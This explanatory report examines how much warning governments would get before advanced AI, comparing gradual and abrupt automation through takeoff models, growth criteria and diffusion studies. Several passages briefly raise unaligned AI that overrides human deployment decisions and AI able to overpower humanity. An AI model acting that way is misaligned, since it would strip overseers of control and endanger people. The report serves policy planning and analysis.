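# Warning time and governance triggers under gradual and abrupt AI automation

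## What warning time is and how the two framings differ

Artificial intelligence may come to do much of the work people now do at computers, including bookkeeping, software engineering and AI research. Governments and AI companies that want protections against AI misuse or sudden unemployment ready by then have to decide what evidence they will act on. Warning time is the time between the first signal reliable enough to act on and the point when the protections must be in place. Its likely length depends on how automation proceeds, which is disputed. Some people expect AI to take over work piece by piece, with years of visible economic change along the way. Others expect most of the change to arrive only when a system can do a whole job without help.

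Suppose a government wants every company that trains the most capable AI systems to guard them against theft. Officials need twelve months to pass the law, hire inspectors and give the companies time to comply. The measure is expensive, so the government would rather wait for a signal than start early. The signal could be a test result, such as an evaluator's finding that the time horizon of AI systems has reached several weeks. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.) It could also be the revenue of AI companies, or official data showing that employers are cutting office staff. The earlier signals would probably be more disputed, with the test result coming first and the employment data, which would persuade nearly everyone, coming last.

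Response time is the time from the chosen signal until the protections are in place, which here is twelve months. Warning is sufficient only if warning time is at least as long as response time. If the signal appears in the employment data eight months before unguarded systems become dangerous, the protections will be four months late, however accurate the data are.

Twelve months is a fairly quick response. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act applies generally from August 2026. Its obligations for high-risk systems start later, in December 2027 for one class of system and August 2028 for another (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). Liu, who writes about robots rather than office work, also proposes that a government should count as having responded only once it has changed an enforceable obligation, opened a formal review, activated a funded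 programme or delivered material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This rule is too lenient for the government in the example, because a formal review provides no protection until it leads to a measure that works.

### From capability to action

Economic signals come late in a sequence of steps that each take time. An AI capability emerges, firms deploy it, the deployment leaves an economic footprint (measurable effects on revenue, adoption, employment, wages and output), someone measures and publishes the footprint, and someone acts on it.

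Deployment takes time because firms have to rearrange work around a new tool, and because a developer may keep its best system for internal use. Even after deployment, the footprint can stay small for a while. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over transport inside a warehouse while people continue to pick, pack and check, and everyone keeps their job title. The change may appear first in hours or wages. Employment statistics generally don't show the shift in tasks, because they record whether a person holds a job.

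Publication delays expert assessments as well as official statistics. The *International AI Safety Report*, meant to appear annually, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the year ended because capabilities were advancing too quickly for an annual schedule. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. They conclude that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

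Some invented figures show how the delays add up. Say that AI able to do a fifth of office tasks appears 36 months before the systems the government is worried about. Firms need 18 months to deploy it widely, the effect on hiring needs another 6 to stand out from ordinary fluctuation, and the statistics office needs 3 to publish. The warning time is then

36 − (18 + 6 + 3) = 9 months,

which is too short for a twelve-month response. A government that acted on a direct test of the AI system, and needed two months to run it, would have 34 months. The technology advanced at the same speed in both cases.

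Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that faster growth of the world economy would lag behind the AI capabilities that cause it, so using growth to forecast AI is like extrapolating global temperature to predict fossil fuel consumption. He thinks the important date for planning is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that it could come years before or years after growth picks up. He argues only that either order is possible, but that is enough to show that the absence of faster growth is weak evidence that the danger is distant.

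### The gradual and the threshold framing

In the gradual framing, the share of work that AI can do rises continuously and affects the economy as it rises. The natural unit for measuring this share is the task. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, for example, used a language model to sort the job tasks in O*NET, a United States database of occupations, by whether a person could do them remotely. If AI takes over such tasks a few at a time, and firms pay for each one, AI revenue and adoption should rise well before AI takes over the last one.

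The researcher Paul Christiano has put a version of this view in terms of economic output, saying that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, records this as a definition of "slow takeoff". A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent now, which is too large a difference for anyone to overlook.

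Under the threshold framing, most of the economic effect arrives once a system can do a whole job unaided. The central example is the drop-in remote worker, an AI system that an employer can give a remote job without rebuilding the workflow around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes such a system in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues, uses the firm's software and works alone on projects that would take a person weeks. Weaker systems need a great deal of integration work before they become useful, and Aschenbrenner expects the drop-in worker to arrive before firms have finished that work, so that economic value jumps. If he is right, AI's economic effect could look modest until shortly before, or even after, systems can do whole jobs unaided.

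### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes two kinds of takeoff. Capability takeoff is how fast AI abilities improve around human level. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effect on the world, or on some part of it, grows around human level. He measures capability takeoff as the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, meaning AI that could readily automate 20 or 100 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Because these thresholds refer to what AI could automate, 20%-AI may exist while firms have automated far less than a fifth of their work.

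Davidson thought capability would probably take about three years to go from 20 to 100 per cent. He expected deployment to take about ten years to go from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95, provided that the systems are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. He expected deployment to be slower because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and organisations facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand important decisions to machines even when the evidence of safety is good. He held this view weakly and listed reasons it might be wrong. A company close to automating its own research may prefer improving its systems to selling them, and then deploy everything at once when improvement slows. Very capable systems might also find ways around the barriers that held back earlier ones, such as by persuading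 regulators in good faith.

He expected the opposite order for unaligned AI. Human decisions about deployment would limit the AI's effect until it could override those decisions, and its effect could then grow very suddenly. In that case, slow adoption would hide the danger without reducing it.

### Two questions inside one dispute

The contrast between gradual and threshold automation combines two separate questions: whether AI capability rises smoothly or jumps, and whether that capability affects the economy soon after it exists. Sarma and colleagues also separate these questions. They treat the speed of AI's spread as its own dimension of disagreement, and they describe "economic skeptics" who may expect very capable AI soon but still expect it to spread slowly. The possible answers to the two questions give four combinations.

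| | Shows up promptly in the economy | Shows up late in the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises smoothly** | Tests, revenue, adoption and employment all move before full automation. Economic signals may be enough. | Tests show the rise. Economic data stay ordinary until late, or until afterwards. |
| **Capability jumps** | Nothing moves before the jump. The economy reacts at once, too late to guard against the new system itself. | Nothing moves before the jump, and the economy stays quiet after it. Only protections against economic disruption still have time. |

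Popular versions of the dispute contrast the top left cell with the bottom row and omit the top right cell, though both of the main authors above expect something close to it. Aschenbrenner firmly expects capability to rise smoothly. His forecast extends straight trend lines, and the jump he predicts is in economic value. Davidson assumes that capability rises continuously with effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) and that adoption lags behind. They disagree about what follows, since Aschenbrenner thinks the drop-in worker will be easy to install and Davidson expects years of delay. Before the drop-in worker arrives, a ministry that watched only economic statistics might see much the same thing under either account as it would before a jump in capability.

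Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which useful systems exist for several years but take a long time to deploy. People are alarmed, profitable applications are everywhere and research is visibly accelerating, yet world economic growth stays at 3 per cent. By the time the older inventions have spread widely enough to raise growth, much stronger systems have arrived, and growth jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without a period at 30 per cent. In this scenario, a government would get years of warning from test results but none from growth figures.

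He also gives an example for the bottom right cell. A state requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price it replaces hardly any workers, but it can outmanoeuvre its opponents. The economy later accelerates gradually, so Christiano's definition would class this as a slow takeoff even though the dangerous capability appeared abruptly.

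Smooth progress can also be steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimetre to the next but too steep to ski. The top left cell is therefore less reassuring than it seems. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays constant and AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Growth in the four years before that is about 2, 7, 20 and 50 per cent. The year of 7 per cent growth, the first that would look plainly abnormal, ends two years before AI output matches human output. That is enough time for a twelve-month response if the statistics come out quickly and officials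 believe them. AI revenue would have shown the tripling sooner.

The value of each cell also depends on what the protection is for. A system that can give advice on building weapons is dangerous as soon as someone can get access to it, even if no firm has found a commercial use for it, so slow adoption shortens the warning that economic data can offer. Mass unemployment requires deployment, so slow adoption leaves more time to prepare for it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tying safety and security measures to developments in capability, while workforce adjustments can respond to observed effects in the labour market. The government in the example is guarding against theft, which is a security concern, so it has good reason not to wait for the employment data.

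### If-then commitments and triggers

A government or company can decide in advance how to respond to a signal by making an if-then commitment, which is a promise or rule that stated protections must be in place if a stated condition holds. That condition is the trigger.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the example of a commitment that applies if an AI model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then ensure that consumers have no easy way to get such help from the model, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. If these protections are not ready, the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Karnofsky suggests defining a novice as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and counting a model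 as dangerous if such a person would have a better than 10 per cent chance of success with its help. This kind of commitment is attractive to people who disagree about timing because those who expect the capability soon get protections soon, while those who think it remote commit themselves to little more than running tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework along these lines by the time he wrote.

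The capability in that example is a danger level, meaning that protections must already be working when a model reaches it. A trigger set at exactly that level leaves no time to build them. Developers also cannot test for the capability directly, because that would mean letting novices make a real weapon, so they use easier substitutes such as questions about biology and chemistry. Although a poor score suggests that the model is still some way from the danger level, a good score does not show how close it is. Karnofsky therefore allows for a "buffer", so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the danger level is near.

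The safety margin is the gap in capability between the trigger and the danger level. The government's twelve months are a length of time, so comparing the two requires knowing the pace of progress. A margin that takes AI developers two years to cross at one pace takes one year if progress is twice as fast, and running the tests and confirming the result uses up part of that year.

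## Why gradual automation would give years of warning

In 2023 Davidson estimated the pace of AI progress with an economic model built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model assumes that AI takes over tasks a few at a time. It covers the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In his central scenario this period lasts about five years, but other plausible inputs make it much longer or shorter.

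### Effective compute and the 10,000-fold gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, makes AI capability depend on one quantity, the effective compute in the largest training run. It is the product of three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, so the second factor is the quality of the hardware and the third is the budget. Software here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. If one operation with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020 algorithms, effective compute has grown tenfold even with no new chips.

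His best guess is that 100%-AI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his central scenario, training 20%-AI would take 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms and training 100%-AI would take 10³⁶. He interpolates between these points, so each increase in effective compute lets AI perform a few more tasks. If the tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase would add 20 percentage points, giving 40 per cent at 10³³, 60 at 10³⁴ and 80 at 10³⁵. He assumes the smooth rise, so the model's results cannot be evidence that automation will be gradual.

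Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train the language model GPT-3 as it had for GPT-2. He guesses that two improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap roughly 100,000-fold. In humans, a brain 10 per cent larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, and extrapolating a long way from that relationship gives a smaller gap of about 100-fold.

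However, the brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, while AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. It could then take over a fifth of cognitive work long before it could do the rest. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's post about the report, gives a historical parallel. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and machines may since have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of them. If AI progress is like this, there will be a long warning period between automating a fifth of cognitive work and automating all of it.

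### What "readily" means

Davidson's definitions depend heavily on the word "readily". AI can readily perform a task if organisations could profitably do the necessary engineering and rearrange the work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. It can readily automate the task only if AI developers also have enough computing power to run copies of it in place of everyone who does the task.

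A system that could handle a fifth of office work only after five years of reorganisation is therefore not 20%-AI. Partial automation often needs a lot of reorganisation because the tasks within a job depend on one another, and firms have arranged them around one person who knows the whole context. Systems may not count as 20%-AI until they are good enough to fit in with little effort, and by then they may be close to doing the whole job. Aschenbrenner expects a jump in economic value for much the same reason. Davidson thinks this difficulty narrows the gap between partial and full automation without closing it.

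### How long the gap takes to cross

If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the crossing time is

years = log(gap) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

For a 10,000-fold gap and fivefold growth a year, the time is 4 ÷ 0.7, or about 5.7 years. Davidson thinks growth between 20%-AI and 100%-AI will probably exceed fivefold a year and could reach a hundredfold, which would cut the time to 2 years. The table applies the formula across his range of gaps.

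| Annual growth in effective compute | 10-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap | 100-million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 21.5 times | 0.8 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 100 times | 0.5 years | 2 years | 4 years |

The length of the warning varies eightfold across a row but less than threefold down a column. It therefore depends more on the difference in difficulty between building 20%-AI and 100%-AI than on how fast developers are going.

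In practice, growth would accelerate because AI would help produce it. Davidson first considers a world that builds AI systems but never uses them. Human investment alone then raises effective compute about threefold a year, and crossing the gap takes 8 years, or 12 once he includes more bottlenecks. He then considers a world where AI does the work it is capable of. AI raises world output, which leaves more money for training runs, and does part of the research on chips and algorithms. This feedback cuts the 12 years to about 5.

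If AI takes over a share *x* of tasks and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), which is 1.25 for a fifth of tasks and 2 for half. AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did, which raises output further until the tasks that still need people limit it. Under Davidson's best guess about that bottleneck, the maximum factor is the cube of the minimum, or about 2 for a fifth of tasks and 8 for half. The same reasoning applies to research, and he expects automation to have sped up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 on a conservative estimate and 1.8 on a more aggressive one by the time 20%-AI exists.

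Davidson's team ran the model 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs, and the median time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI was about three years. That median was shorter than the time in the central scenario, mainly because the typical gap in these runs was smaller. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of the model, puts the median at 3.6 years.

### The odds of a short warning

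Davidson then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out, such as jumps in capability and the time needed to start using AI in research. His post gives the following probabilities for the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% |
| Under 1 year | about 25% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% |
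| Under 10 years | about 80% |

He says that further arguments could easily change these numbers a lot, and that in hindsight he will probably think them unreasonable even given what he knew. They also depend on how hard he thinks 100%-AI is to build. If his median estimate of the computation it needs were 100,000 times lower, he would put 40 per cent on less than a year and 70 per cent on less than three. If full automation is easier than he expects, it will probably come sooner and with less warning.

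On the main set of figures, a government that needed twelve months to respond, and recognised 20%-AI on the day it appeared, would still have about a one in four chance of finishing after 100%-AI arrived. In his strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson points out that the first clear warning signs of dangerous AI would probably come after 20%-AI, and that AI able to overpower humanity would probably come before 100%-AI. Warning time is the period between those signs and the arrival of that AI, so the government would have even less time to respond.

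Even with no discontinuity, Davidson estimates about a 15 per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it lasts less than five. Smooth progress can be that fast if the gap is small and developers quickly devote a much larger share of the world's chips to their biggest training run. In the table above, crossing a tenfold gap takes six months at a growth rate of a hundredfold a year. He gives only about a 6 per cent chance of a substantial discontinuity around human level, which he defines as more than ten years of progress, at earlier rates, happening at once.

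He expects AI to take over AI research before most other office work, so he estimates a somewhat longer period between AI being able to readily automate 20 per cent of AI research and being able to readily automate all of it. He sees about a 10 per cent chance that this period lasts less than a year and a 30 per cent chance that it lasts less than three years.

By late 2026 nobody could say with confidence whether 20%-AI existed, because, as the full *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges, the share of tasks that AI could readily automate cannot be measured directly. Some of the inputs, such as investment, are easier to check. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and that world spending on computation would then double about every three years. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford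 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Corporate investment covers more than spending on chips, and one year is a short record. Still, either AI had already reached the 6 per cent level or investors moved before it did, and in both cases investment grew faster than he assumed, which suggests a shorter warning.

### Ten trillion dollars a year

Economic warning is possible under the gradual framing because even partial automation would be very valuable. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it pays for human labour. Davidson estimates that 20%-AI could readily add $10 trillion a year, which is a fifth of the amount paid for labour.

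This is a tenth of world output, or more than three years of ordinary growth. How easily economists could notice a gain of this size depends on how quickly firms use the AI. If firms put 20%-AI to work over two years, growth would rise by about five percentage points, to around 8 per cent. Economists would notice that, because according to figures in the *Takeoff speeds report*, world growth last exceeded 5 per cent in 2006, and its five-year average last did so in 1974. If the same gain took ten years, it would add only one point a year, and economists might argue for a long time about whether AI was responsible.

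In Davidson's simulations, median growth in world output, converted from doubling times to annual rates, is about 3 per cent ten years before 100%-AI, 9 per cent five years before, 33 per cent two years before and 170 per cent one year before. Growth would thus become plainly abnormal about five years ahead. However, the model assumes that AI is put to work as soon as it is capable, and Davidson warns that this probably makes the growth rates too high. If every effect came three years later, growth would reach 9 per cent only two years before 100%-AI, and a five-year delay would remove the lead completely.

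### Christiano's criterion

In 2018, Christiano defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling must come before the first two-year doubling. A doubling time of *n* years corresponds to annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1. He reasoned that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will already have raised growth a great deal by the time the latter arrives.

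| Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 24 years (roughly the current rate) | 2.9% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The *Takeoff speeds report* focuses on the ratio between one doubling time and the next, because a low ratio means growth accelerates gradually. If output now takes 24 years to double and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, output will double in 12, 6, 3 and then 1.5 years before it first doubles in less than a year. Those four doublings add up to 22.5 years of faster growth. From the same starting point, this period lasts 7.5 years if each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, and 3 years if each takes an eighth as long.

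In 2017 Christiano's best guess was a ratio of about 2. History gives this some support. None of the five doublings of world output since 1913 was more than twice as fast as the one before, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. But AI Impacts found that the ratio may have exceeded 4 around the time people took up farming, which is a possible precedent for a sharper break. Davidson expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios a little below 2, but he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 per cent.

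These calculations assume that the growth rate is constant within each doubling. In Davidson's simulations it keeps accelerating, from 9 per cent to 170 per cent in four years. Most of the growth in a four-year doubling could come in the last year or two, as in the earlier example of AI output that triples every year.

So far the criterion has been neither met nor violated, because world growth is still ordinary and no four-year doubling has begun. Under the criterion, if the first one-year doubling started in January 2031, output would have to double between January 2027 and that date. Anyone who expects economic transformation that early must either expect growth to pick up almost immediately or give up on a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

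### Growth before full automation in GATE

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the remote-work study described earlier, has since built a similar model with a more detailed economy. In *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment produces effective compute, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, part of which goes back into investment. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and spending on chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time.

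*GATE* also assumes gradual automation. The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100 per cent. Computing power left over from training is used to run "digital workers", which work alongside people on the tasks AI can do. The tasks are complements (more of one cannot fully make up for too little of another), so the tasks that only people can do hold back growth, which economists call a Baumol effect.

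Even with this brake, growth accelerates early. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Davidson's formula helps to explain why. At *GATE*'s default bottleneck strength, unlimited AI labour on 30 per cent of tasks would multiply the effective supply of labour by about 2.5, if displaced workers moved to other tasks. Even part of that increase within a few years would mean very fast growth.

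Potlogea and Ho also added assumptions meant to slow growth in the model. They made investors uncertain about how much AI could automate, let developers capture only part of the value of their research, and prevented displaced workers from moving to other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak.

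If each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20 per cent of tasks, as in the even spacing above, going from 40 to 100 per cent takes a thousandfold increase. That gives 4.3 years of warning if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and 1.5 years if it grows a hundredfold. This rough estimate mixes two models and leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI, which Potlogea and Ho list among the things *GATE* does not explicitly model. Any delay in adoption or in publishing the data shortens the warning time.

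*GATE*'s numbers have not matched events. Its default run had the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which they compare with actual commitments of around $500 billion. Adding investor uncertainty and weaker research incentives to the model lowers the planner's figure only from 24 to 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap, including fear of regulation and the possibility that the model is wrong in ways investors can see, but do not settle on one. In its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as qualitative.

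The order of events in *GATE* has held up better. In the model, investment surges before AI produces much value, because the planner anticipates the returns. Corporate investment did surge in 2025, while the economy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* describes the evidence of economy-wide productivity gains as early and mixed. Investment may therefore be one of the first economic signals to change, but it is harder to interpret than growth because it reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

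### Diffusion over decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer transition than either model predicts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, adopting those products, and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does not directly speed up the later stages.

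In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI's effects will take decades because so many things have to go right before it is useful across the economy. Earlier technologies also took decades to spread. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took about four decades to go from 0 to 70 per cent of American households, and the telephone took about six. It also finds that diffusion times have generally been falling.

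Narayanan and Kapoor argue in one essay that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, according to *At a glance*, a list of their essays. If they are right, societies will have many years to watch AI spread and adjust their rules.

The record to late 2026 partly supports each side. Individuals took up AI much faster than the history of electricity would suggest, with generative AI reaching nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI. Firms have been slower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses United States Census Bureau data, found that 18 per cent of firms were using AI around the start of 2026, most of them in three or fewer business functions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI's economic impact could be much greater even if development stopped at once, and blamed slow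 adoption by companies, as Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports. Three years of data cannot show whether this lag will last decades, but they do show that people try AI tools much faster than businesses reorganise around them.

Slow diffusion lengthens the warning only if it also delays the danger. Narayanan thinks the bottlenecks delay AI's harmful effects as well as its useful ones. This is plausible for mass unemployment but much less so for theft or help with weapons, which do not depend on wide adoption.

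Warning time also depends on whether developers can build very capable AI without first putting weaker versions to work. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay's assumptions, raises the possibility that human-level AI cannot be developed in isolation from the real world. Each advance would then depend on experience from real workplaces, and economic effects would appear before the most capable systems did. If developers can make most of the progress internally, the decades-long diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would delay the economic evidence while capability kept rising. In a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Faster diffusion would also shorten the delay between AI gaining a capability and its effects appearing in economic statistics, which would be useful even to people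 who reject his forecast.

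## How full automation could arrive with little economic footprint

Even if AI capability rises smoothly, its effects might not appear in economic data until systems can do whole jobs. Firms may decide that partial systems are not worth installing. Developers may keep their strongest systems for their own research, and regulation or caution may slow adoption. Some parts of the economy may also limit total output even after AI has taken over most office work.

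### Integration costs and the "sonic boom"

Aschenbrenner's case for a jump in economic value, which he calls a "sonic boom", depends on how long firms need to fit partly capable AI into their work. Someone must connect a system to the firm's files and software, divide tasks into pieces it can handle, and check the results. In Situational Awareness, he calls this integration "schlep" and thinks it could plausibly take longer than developing drop-in remote workers, which would need hardly any of it.

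He expected developers to finish before their customers because the missing pieces looked small to him in 2024. A model needed the background knowledge a new employee picks up in the first month, which he thought developers might supply by letting it read far more company material at once. It also needed to work on a problem for the equivalent of weeks instead of minutes, which he thought might take only a little extra training in planning and correcting errors. Finally, it needed to operate a computer as a person does.

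Firms that expect rapid AI progress have a reason to delay integrating current systems, and that delay would keep AI's economic footprint small. Suppose an integration project takes 12 months, costs $1 million and then saves $100,000 a month until a drop-in AI worker makes it obsolete. A manager who expects that worker in five years would go ahead, because the project would save $4.8 million by then. A manager who expects it in 18 months would do better to wait, because the project would save only $600,000.

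However, the argument applies mainly to large projects. An employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a document needs no new workflow, and a small project that pays for itself in three months is worth doing even if its product will soon be obsolete. Many such uses could add up to a lot of revenue. Aschenbrenner himself expected the economic value of AI models to grow tenfold every year or two. At the slower rate, $10 billion a year would become $1 trillion a year in four years. Investors and officials would see that rise well before the final jump, which he describes only as "somewhat discontinuous".

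### Jobs as chains of steps

A job can also become automatable suddenly because it consists of many steps that must all go right. If a system completes each step with the same probability, and one failure ruins the result, its chance of completing the job is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability of each step | Success on a 10-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
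|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Increasing reliability on each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate on a ten-step job by 55 percentage points, from about 35 to 90 per cent. An employer who needs the job done properly nine times out of ten could use the more reliable system but not the other.

How sudden this is in practice depends on how fast errors decline. If the error rate halves every six months, it takes about 20 months to fall from 10 to 1 per cent. Success on the ten-step job would be 35 per cent at the start, 60 per cent after six months and 78 per cent after a year, so anyone testing systems on whole jobs would have warning of the change. Because jobs differ in length, the effect on employment would also be spread over several years. At the same pace, the 100-step job would reach 90 per cent success about 20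 months after the ten-step job. A system that notices and fixes its own mistakes would succeed more often than the table shows.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic theory on this kind of calculation. In their model, a worker can hand several consecutive steps to AI and check only the final output. Checking takes the same effort however long the chain is, so a firm may give AI even a step that a person would do better in isolation. But a longer chain is more likely to fail, and the worker must then run it again. The expected time is therefore

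time for one attempt ÷ probability that every step succeeds

A ten-step chain needs 2.9 attempts on average if each step is 90 per cent reliable, and 1.1 if each is 99 per cent reliable. Suppose that setting up and checking one attempt takes 40 per cent as long as doing the job by hand. The chain then takes 115 per cent of the manual time at the lower reliability, so it saves no time, and 44 per cent at the higher one. If checking is easy and an attempt takes only 10 per cent of the manual time, the chain already saves about 70 per cent at the lower reliability. Sudden gains are therefore more likely in jobs where the AI's work is hard to check.

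Demirer and colleagues also show how steady improvement in AI can lead a firm to reorganise abruptly. Their example has a short step that needs an expert and a long routine step that is easier for AI. They measure cost as skill multiplied by time, and AI quality as the probability of completing a task of standard difficulty. Without AI, the work costs 18. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the routine step, and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it is cheaper to have one less skilled worker supervise AI on both steps. The cost then drops to about 4 at a quality of 0.9 and to 2 at a quality of 1, so most of the saving comes from the last quarter of the improvement.

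How much AI helps with a job also depends on the order of the steps. A lecturer can delegate background research, slides and examples to AI in one block, while a tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student. Tutoring may therefore benefit little from AI until a system can run the whole session.

The researchers' data support the idea that AI works best on adjacent steps. They combined occupational task lists with human ratings of which tasks suit AI and records of how people use Anthropic's models, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. AI did a substantially smaller share of the work in occupations where the suitable steps were scattered, even after the researchers accounted for the number of suitable steps. This is evidence about which jobs use AI, but it does not show that any firm's use of it has jumped.

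A jump inside one firm need not produce a jump in the economy, because firms that do different work would reach their thresholds at different times. Demirer and colleagues derive a smooth relationship between AI and total output, but they assume every firm has the same job design, so their result doesn't show whether firms would reorganise together. Firms might do so if most of them bought the same few AI models and an upgrade made many chains worthwhile at once.

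### Weak links and economic output

Even full automation of office work might raise GDP surprisingly little. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks weak links and, as *GATE* does, treat them as complements, so the tasks that aren't automated limit output. For example, a construction firm with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs people to lay the bricks.

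They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If the automated tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task compensates for less of another. Tasks act as weak links only when σ is below 1. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of United States GDP, and with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 per cent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise output by about 18 per cent with σ at 0.3, the value used in the paper's simulations. Spread over ten years, this gain would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

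The result is sensitive to σ. The same automation would raise output by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5 and more than triple it with σ at 0.75. The calculation also omits what displaced office workers would produce in other jobs.

The people who do this work would certainly notice, since AI could then replace labour worth a third of GDP. Weak links therefore explain why GDP might give little warning, but not why employment or wages would change little if firms were using the AI. It is less clear whether AI companies' revenue would give warning. In the model, competition drives down the price of abundant tasks so far that their share of total spending shrinks towards zero, so AI companies could earn a modest share of GDP while doing an enormous amount of work.

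Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In one case, machines keep improving relative to workers at the historical rate for American private business, and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. They run this case with every task eventually automated, with 3 per cent of tasks never automated, and with an intermediate version, and growth follows nearly the same path in all three for the next 75 years. In this case, nobody could tell from growth figures for decades whether full automation was coming.

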